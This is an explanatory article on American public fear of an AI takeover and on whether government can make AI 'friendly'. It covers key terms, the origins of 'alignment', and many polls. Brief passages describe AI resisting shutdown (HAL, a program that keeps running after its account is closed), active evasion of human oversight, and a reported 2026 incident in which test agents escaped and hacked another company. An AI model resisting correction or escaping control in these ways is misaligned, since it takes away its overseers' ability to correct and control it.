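# Public fear of an AI takeover, and whether governments can make AI friendly

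## What do people mean by an AI takeover and a friendly AI?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold decisive power instead of people, against human wishes. The idea developed in novels, plays and films, and since the 2010s well-known scientists and heads of technology companies have said it could really happen. People who do not work on AI tend to see it as a political question and ask whether the government should make sure that AI is friendly.

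Asking governments to make AI friendly assumes that AI could take control, that somebody knows how to make it friendly, and that governments can compel companies to do so. When governments made seat belts compulsory, people were dying in crashes, manufacturers already knew how to make a belt that held, and an inspector could see whether a car had one. With AI, the danger, the remedy and the means of enforcement are all in dispute, and each assumption can fail without the others. Even if a takeover is likely, engineers may be unable to guarantee a friendly machine, in which case no company could comply with a law requiring one. If a method did work, every company able to build such systems would still have to adopt it, including those abroad.

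### The basic terms

The six or so main terms in this debate overlap in casual use, and an everyday example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a restaurant owner lets an AI program handle her orders, bookings and payments to suppliers.

| Term | Meaning | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | A future in which AI systems, not people, hold the decisive power over what happens, against human wishes | Programs like hers also run the suppliers, the bank and the town hall, and no owner, customer or mayor can overrule them |
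| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system; a takeover is its extreme case | She cancels an order and the program places it again; she closes its account and it carries on from another |
| Misuse | Harm that people do with AI as their instrument, as opposed to harm from what the system does on its own | A rival uses a similar program to write two hundred fake reviews of her kitchen |
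| Alignment | The technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend | She asks for less waste, and the program orders so little fish that the kitchen runs out by eight; alignment is the work of closing that gap |
| Friendly AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people | She tells the program to hide a bad batch of mussels from her guests, and it refuses, because its goals include their health |
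| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task | The chess program on her phone beats any grandmaster; a superintelligence would have that lead in law, science, bookkeeping and persuasion too |

Misuse is easy to confuse with takeover. The program that writes the fake reviews is doing what its user intends, and better alignment would only make its fakes more convincing. In the usual takeover story, the system does something nobody intended, and nobody can stop it. The two can overlap, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, points out that a person could also design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less of it.

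Specialists have not agreed on one meaning for "loss of control." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that slips past one of its own guardrails technically counts as a small instance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that writers mostly have a takeover by capable, misaligned AI in mind, but often do not say what control is or what exactly people would lose. A headline that uses the phrase could therefore be about a misbehaving chatbot or the end of human rule, and only the stricter sense bears on the fear of a takeover.

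### A seizure or a slow handover

In the popular version of an AI takeover, machines suddenly stop obeying people. Researchers also describe a slower route, in which AI never seizes control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the distinction between active and passive loss of control from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions to AI because their competitors do and because they have come to trust the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control, and adds that people might also release highly autonomous systems on purpose.

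The passive route might begin with one bank letting a model decide on loans. Its costs fall, a rival follows, and fifteen years later no bank employs anyone who could judge an application by hand. No AI has rebelled, and each manager along the way made a defensible choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence for one contributing factor, "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. Whether the result counts as a takeover depends on what people want. If they are content with the loan software, they have delegated a job. The word "takeover" begins to fit when they want the decisions back but cannot get them, and the same holds for most of what matters in a society.

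Active and passive loss of control do not always correspond to sudden and slow loss. For example, a system could actively work around its overseers for years without anyone noticing. Research also concentrates on the active form. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals with that form, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* covers only active cases that no human intended. So the evidence experts cite on loss of control will often be about machines that evade control, with little about people who give it away.

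### Where the picture comes from

The idea of an AI takeover on a particular date owes much to fiction, although the oldest book people usually cite contains no uprising. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose inhabitants have banned machines for fear of what they might become. As *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes in a footnote, the machines never take control, even though Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, cited the novel for that idea.

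The story of artificial workers revolting against their makers dates from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which they kill most of humanity. The play also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills nearly all the crew after concluding that their readiness to switch it off endangers the mission. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, turns on humanity and hunts the survivors with armed robots. News outlets have often used imagery from the film to illustrate articles on AI, including articles about quite modest advances. A later section discusses how well these stories match researchers' concerns.

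### From "friendly" to "aligned"

"Friendly AI" is a technical term from about 2000, though people who ask for friendly AI probably don't know that. In September 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at a non-profit called the Singularity Institute, said he would take time off from a longer paper to write a small companion piece called "Friendly AI". He announced a first draft on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and by then the piece was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. A short introduction for general readers, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), went online on 3 May, and Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) formally launched on 15 June.

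The book defines Friendly AI by behaviour, as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far beyond the human level they may later go. Yudkowsky insists that the word implies no particular inner mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also rules out any safety that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since in his view such tricks fail in the long run. He leaves partly open what exactly counts as friendly, and expects twenty futurists to give twenty answers, but he gives Skynet and the "agents" of *The Matrix* as clear examples of unfriendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* uses the same two films to make the distinction. The term thus began as the opposite of the Hollywood machine, which is roughly what lay people asking about friendly AI still mean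 by it. Yudkowsky did not look to the state to bring it about, however, and his chapter on policy puts a minus sign beside regulation.

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed its vocabulary in 2014. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. By smarter-than-human, it meant "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper divided the task into three problems: how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify goals that are in fact beneficial, and how to ensure that the system cooperates while its programmers correct the mistakes its first version is bound to contain. It presented these as problems still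 to be researched, so alignment was not a property that a company could simply add.

The term "alignment" seems to have come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, credits him with the phrase "value alignment problem" and compares the problem to pointing a rocket in a particular direction once it is built. In a forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a contributor from MIRI remembers Russell suggesting the term to the institute in 2014. Another thread, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, cites an earlier use of "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper that had drawn only 18 citations, and says "alignment" spread more widely in 2018, when a newsletter and a discussion site for researchers adopted it. These accounts are reconstructions by people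 close to the events, and some details may be wrong. One contributor to the second thread, who teaches undergraduates, prefers "AI safety" because newcomers find it far clearer, which is a fair complaint given that the public has strong views on the subject.

Soares and Fallenstein used "aligned" for a system with good goals, but many people now use it for a system that does what its developer or user intends. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a forum essay, proposes two separate names: "aimability" for getting a system to do what its owner wants, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. The essay argues that almost all technical work on alignment is in practice work on aimability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the meaning open by defining a misaligned system as one that tends to conflict with the intentions of developers,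 users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants the government to make AI friendly, because a restaurant program perfectly aligned with its owner will hide the bad mussels when she tells it to.

### How developers make a model

Developers of today's AI models mostly write code for a procedure by which the model learns, so friendly or aligned behaviour has to be largely learned too. The model is a network of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, which are numbers known as weights. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands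 of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and feedback. Human raters, or automatic checks in fields such as mathematics, mark outputs as good or bad, and the procedure makes the rewarded kind more likely. Engineers also add hand-written rules around the finished model, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers. In Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, the manufacturer builds three laws into every robot, and the first forbids it to harm a human being. Today's models contain no such written law that anyone could check or amend, and researchers still understand their inner workings poorly. Researchers therefore have to test what a model has learned, and sometimes it has learned the wrong lesson. In one experiment, they trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it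 and went to the old spot.

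## How many people fear an AI takeover?

Between a third and three-quarters of American adults fear an AI takeover, depending on the question. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. When asked in the same poll which of two dangers concerned them more, 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% chose humans using AI to harm it.

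The two figures are compatible because the 73% includes everyone who had the worry, while the 33% includes only those who ranked it above another one. Both come from American polls, which don't measure how common the fear is in Britain or Japan.

### Four polls in one month

Three other national polls took place in the same month, while warnings from inside the AI industry were in the news. The London firm Public First conducted one of them for the news outlet Politico. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

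Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others, according to a YouGov poll for CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

The fourth poll, by Reuters and the research company Ipsos, is easy to misread because its main result is also 73%. That is the share of respondents who worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents may have been thinking only of hacking or lost jobs, so the result is weak evidence of how many fear a takeover.

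The sample details for the Quinnipiac poll come from a second-hand report, Alahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Quinnipiac University usually has live interviewers call random telephone numbers.

| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
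| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 | The same adults | More concerned about autonomous AI agents than about humans using AI for harm | 33% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online, ±2.2 points | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
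| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 | 1,277 adults, online, ±3 points | Worried that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% |

The margins of error in the table account for chance in which people each pollster reached. They are too small to explain the ten-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63%. Part of the gap may come from how easily people could avoid answering. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no view on human survival, while about 15% of Politico's are missing from the published answers, presumably because they chose "don't know". Among respondents who took a position, 74% were worried in both polls. The two polls used different scales, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that their results are closer than the headline figures imply.

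Middle answers also make up much of the headline figures. Excluding "somewhat concerned" and "moderate" leaves 38% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll and 37% in the Politico poll. A large minority therefore holds a strong version of the fear.

Fewer people expect AI to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% said extinction because of AI was likely, though only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The 27% figure is consistent with 73% being concerned, because people can worry about an event they don't expect.

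Even the 17% who said "almost certain" in Politico's poll are hard to interpret. A respondent might have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that it will almost certainly be able to. The second belief is much weaker, since even an optimist could believe that nuclear weapons are able to destroy humanity.

"Fear" may be too strong a word for what many people feel. In a poll from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to pick any number of words from a list to describe their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%), while 23% chose "scared" and the same share chose "hopeful". The question covered AI in general, so some of those who chose "scared" may not have been thinking of a takeover.

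### Machines, or the people who use them

Asking people whether AI threatens human survival is an imperfect way to measure fear of a takeover. Someone may say yes because they worry that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus, which would be misuse rather than a takeover. Someone else who does fear a takeover may say no because they expect machines to take control but leave everyone alive.

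Quinnipiac's comparison of the two dangers separates the machine's own actions from human misuse, but it makes people choose between them. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the result that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. The ranking supports him, but the 52% who put human misuse first may also worry about autonomous machines. Since 73% of adults were concerned about survival, at least a quarter of all adults must have given both answers. When the CBS News poll asked about each danger separately, majorities were worried about both.

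Most Americans seem to have some fear of machines acting on their own, but most of them seem to fear something else about AI more. That ranking makes sense given the evidence ordinary people have, since fraudsters already use AI to imitate voices and faces, while an AI takeover of a country has never happened.

None of the September questions covered the slow handover of decisions to AI, but an earlier poll came closer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March. In it, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. About half (51%) opposed using AI to select military targets, while 36% were in favour.

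The same interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted a combination of human and AI, 14% wanted the human alone, and 3% were content with the AI alone. The people who wanted a human involved were not picturing a machine revolt.

The wish for human control is about as widespread as the fear of extinction, or slightly more so. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

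People also seem to fear AI even though most don't expect it to become superintelligent in the next ten years. In the spring poll, YouGov asked how AI would compare with professionals a decade from now. Only 14% expected it to be better at running a business, while 44% expected it to be worse. For writing legislation, 17% expected it to be better and 44% worse, and for complex ethical decisions, 13% expected it to be better and 56% worse. These views could still be consistent with fear of AI. Some people may be thinking of a later date, and others may fear a powerful machine precisely because they expect its judgement to be poor.

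### Has the fear grown?

The oldest useful figures on fear of human extinction from AI come from YouGov, which has repeated one question over several years. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

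By the end of 2024 the total had fallen to 36%, according to a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults conducted from 27 November to 3 December and reported by MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) later found more people concerned about the end of the human race than in March of that year. Fear was therefore already common in 2023, eased by the end of 2024, and rose again in 2025. It may have eased because chatbots became familiar, but that is only a guess, since the polls don't show why it fell.

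Pollsters have tracked opinions about AI in general for longer. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the results of a series run with Bentley University on whether people think AI does more harm or more good.

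| Series | What the figure counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
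| YouGov, in YouGov and MarketingProfs | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (2023), 36% (late 2024) |

The polls show different recent trends. Pew's figure jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. Gallup's and YouGov's fell and then recovered. Quinnipiac's rose by 11 points in eleven months. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell by seven, from 18% to 11%. On balance, more of the rise in pessimism came from people who previously had no opinion than from former optimists.

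The levels differ because Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% of adults did. Quinnipiac reports only harm, good and no opinion, so its results show more people on the side of harm. Comparing Gallup's 39% from 2026 with Quinnipiac's 55% could give the false impression that opinion of AI had worsened sharply within months.

Overall concern about AI has stayed flat in Pew's surveys because opposite shifts in two age groups cancelled out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup also finds that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024.

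This shift is weak evidence that young adults have grown more afraid of a takeover, because they also became more pessimistic about jobs over the same period. In Gallup's poll, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Someone who worries about finding work could say that AI does more harm than good without fearing a takeover.

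### Did the events of summer 2026 move the figures?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing. The incident had at most a small effect on general opinion. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, which the university describes as little changed.

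In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of adults who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which The Straits Times notes was the highest since the question was first asked in March. But the rise could be chance, because the September poll has a margin of error of three points, and if the August sample was about the same size, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about four points.

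A question about day-to-day life also poorly measures changes in the fear of extinction. A person can conclude from the July attack that machines may one day escape human control and still find AI useful for recipes. To detect a change, pollsters would need to ask the same question about survival before and after July. Quinnipiac's March release reports no such question, and the Pew survey ended on 28 June, so it can serve only as a baseline for later polls.

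In early June, 27% of voters polled by The Argument thought extinction from AI likely. In mid-September, 37% of adults polled by Politico thought the risk of destruction significant or almost certain. The ten-point difference may not reflect any change in opinion over the summer, because a significant risk need not be a likely one. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in five could sensibly call it significant but unlikely.

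Even a clear rise in fear in September would be hard to attribute to the attack, because there was other prominent AI news that month. A researcher publicly left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Public First began interviewing for Politico the next day. According to the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of adults had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown.

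The Express Tribune reports that about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of the end of humanity mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The September polls may therefore reflect alarming statements by famous people as much as the attack itself.

The evidence for a slower change in mood is stronger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans describe themselves as worried about AI, and that the share who call themselves angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The July attack came near the end of that period.

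### Takeover beside other fears

Most polls use a different question for each fear, which makes fears hard to compare. In a survey on technology, YouGov asked Americans about many fears on one scale. It found 84% very or somewhat concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation, 83% on personal privacy, 79% on children's development and 76% on government surveillance. About half as many, 41%, were concerned about the possibility that a technology will end the human race. That question was not about AI alone, and the answers might differ if it were.

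YouGov notes that in the 2023 poll, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

Job losses are the most widespread expectation. The share of adults who think AI will reduce the number of American jobs is 64% in YouGov's spring poll, 70% in Quinnipiac's March poll, 71% in Pew's and 79% in Gallup's. The questions differ, since Gallup asks about the next ten years and Pew about the next twenty. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% in April 2025, a bigger change than in the answers to its question about harm.

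Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway at all hours.

He is less typical than he sounds. Only 30% of employed Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. Taken at face value, far more Americans are concerned that AI will threaten the human race than that it will take their job. Other questions show the same pattern. In YouGov's spring poll, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected one on their own life. People tend to see AI as a danger to everybody else, and a takeover, which would happen to everyone at once, may be the clearest example. Such a concern can be sincere and still have little effect on what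 a person does from day to day.

People also worry about AI's effects on their bills and neighbourhoods. Quinnipiac University found 65% of adults opposed to an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of the opponents cited electricity costs as a reason. Those opponents make up nearly half of all adults, more than the 38% who in September were very concerned about human survival. Water use was a reason for 64% of the opponents and noise for 41%. An Associated Press poll cited in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* found that about two-thirds of Democrats, half of independents and four in ten Republicans are highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that privacy came out worst in a Fox News poll of voters published in April, with 63% saying AI hurts it, compared with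 56% for job creation and 42% for the national economy.

The same people often hold several of these fears, so they do not simply compete with the fear of machines. CBS News notes that those who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritize protecting workers as to want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

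### Who is more afraid

Americans divide less by party on this question than on most controversies. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, even though Trump has played down the danger. According to Landymore, the "almost certain" group is evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

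Democrats are more concerned than Republicans about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. The gap was smaller when people who were "somewhat concerned" were included, with totals of 89% and 78%. Women were more likely than men to be very concerned (44% compared with 32%).

People who say they know a lot about AI tend to be more worried about it, contrary to the common assumption that people fear AI because they do not understand it. In the same poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In YouGov's late 2024 survey, 49% of people who claimed a great deal of knowledge were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. Regular use does not seem to calm people much either. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily AI users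 said they were worried, about the same as the public as a whole.

These are people's own estimates of what they know, and someone who has only watched a lot of videos about the end of the world may well answer "a great deal". Worry may also lead people to look for information. Work experience is a firmer measure, and the difference nearly disappears when it is used. Among people who have ever worked in the technology industry, 43% told YouGov that they were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

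## What do people want governments to do, and do they trust them?

Most Americans want the government to set safety rules for AI, although most also doubt that it can do so well. In an Associated Press and NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half thought it highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China, which is Donald Trump's reason for not slowing AI development.

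Other pollsters got almost the same result on the speed of AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In January, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast.

But a voter who answers "too fast" might want a ban, safety tests, or just more time to train for another job, so a government can't tell from that answer what to do.

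### Standards, bans and off switches

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling organisation, on what kind of rules people prefer. The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using opt-in panels, whose members had signed up to answer surveys, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. The title favours one reading of the results, but the institute published every question in full in *AI Toplines* (2026), so anyone can check the wording.

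Most of the main questions were forced choices, in which respondents had to pick one of two policies or say they were not sure.

| The choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required government review of new models, or voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
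| Safety standards led by government, or by companies | 62% to 24% |
| No new data centres in your community, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| No new data centres in your community, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% |

The mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including ones that stop a model from evading human control or helping to make bioweapons. Under "no regulation", only a model's users would be held responsible for illegal activity. The ban would prohibit building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

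Support for the ban was 63% in one question and 21% in another, but this could happen without any voter changing their mind. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is standards. If a headline said that 63% of voters want to ban more powerful AI, that figure would include voters like this, who would prefer standards.

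The same thing happened with data centres. When the only alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to keep new ones out of their community. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails, 38% wanted to keep them out and 47% chose to let them in. Opposition fell from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans.

The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. That may be right, but the 19-point drop has other possible explanations. The guardrails applied to the AI systems and would not have addressed electricity costs, water or noise, which were common complaints among opponents in Quinnipiac University's March poll. Some people who object to a data centre may therefore be objecting to unregulated AI. But the regulated option also mentioned job protections such as retraining, so voters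 worried about work could have switched for that reason alone.

The institute also says that its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but the question that produced the 78% to 8% result did not. It described the dangers that standards would address, but mentioned no cost, delay or advantage to China. Another question did include the critics' case that government testing could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. In response, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it. Objections don't always make much difference, since 71% still favoured a bill for compulsory safety tests after a similar warning. The lower figures are probably a better guide to how a real proposal would do, because its opponents would make their case in public.

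The institute found that 86% of voters want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. But respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement that included no drawbacks or alternatives. Few people would object in principle to being able to turn a machine off, whether or not engineers could guarantee it. The institute also found that 84% agreed with a single statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Respondents who believed only one of these claims had no way to say so.

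82% agreed with a third statement, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 21% chose the ban when they could choose standards instead, even though this statement sounds close to a ban. The two answers can be consistent, because an AI system could be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. But it is also much easier to agree with a cautious statement than to choose a ban over another policy that sounds safe.

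### How far do Americans trust their government?

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an Ipsos survey conducted in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In the United States, 31% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the countries. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. Trust was also low in Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Great Britain (39%).

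In a 2023 Fox News poll, 39% of registered voters had a great deal or some confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, though about three-quarters thought it important that the federal government regulate AI. Confidence was 38% in June 2025 (Fox News, 2025) and 36% in January 2026. These differences are within the margin of error, so the events of those years seem to have had little effect on overall confidence.

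| Source | Date | What the figure counts | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 2023 | Confidence that the government can properly regulate AI | 39% | 59% |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March–April 2025 | Trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% | – |
| Pew, in Stanford HAI | Spring 2025 | Trust in the government to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 47% |
| Fox News | June 2025 | Confidence that the government can properly regulate AI | 38% | 62% |
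| Fox News | January 2026 | Confidence that the government can properly regulate AI | 36% | 63% |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | – | 67% |

In the spring of 2025, Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, while Pew found that 44% did. The difference may come from the wording, since a person can think a government capable of regulating AI but unlikely to do it responsibly. The 31% is therefore the low end of a range, although none of these polls found that a majority of Americans trusted the government. Pew also found that 43% of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, almost as many as trusted their own government.

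Although the overall figures are steady, the parties also differ. In June 2025, 52% of Republicans told Fox News they thought the government could regulate AI properly, compared with 30% of Democrats and 25% of independents. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, so many people probably answer with the current administration in mind. A Democrat who distrusts the government on AI in 2026 might trust the same agencies under another president.

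A change of president would probably not restore trust completely. In the Associated Press and NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told reporters that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they want. She didn't expect the Democrats to do a better job, but still thought "we need to try to do something" to protect children and privacy.

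### Which part of government should decide?

Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December poll of 1,001 registered voters, which a Democratic and a Republican research firm conducted for Fox News. Of those polled, 28% wanted the technology industry itself to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation at all.

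Industry came first in this list, but the three government options split the vote and together received 61%. That is close to the 62% who preferred government-led to company-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey. A clear majority wants some part of government to regulate AI, but no single part has the support of more than about a quarter of voters.

Fox News asked voters a different question in May 2026, and the results make industry look more popular. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. Respondents could give this answer for all three, and someone who holds companies responsible may still not want them to write the rules. In the same poll, 77% said it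 was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% thought that regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation.

Although young voters increasingly dislike AI, they are less eager than older voters for the government to regulate it. In May, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review of new models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Balara notes that in December younger voters tended to think the industry should monitor its own products.

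Polls on the roles of the federal government and the states in AI policy seem to contradict each other. In a 2026 poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead on AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were unsure. But the AI Policy Institute reports that 70% of voters want the states to keep some authority over AI, and that only 16% would bar them from regulating it.

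The conflict mostly disappears when the 70% is broken down. It consists of 20% who thought states should be allowed to set their own AI rules and 50% who thought states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. A voter who wants one national law, but also wants protection until it passes, would tell Annenberg that the federal government should lead and tell the institute that states may act in the meantime. The closest match to Annenberg's 15% is the institute's 20%.

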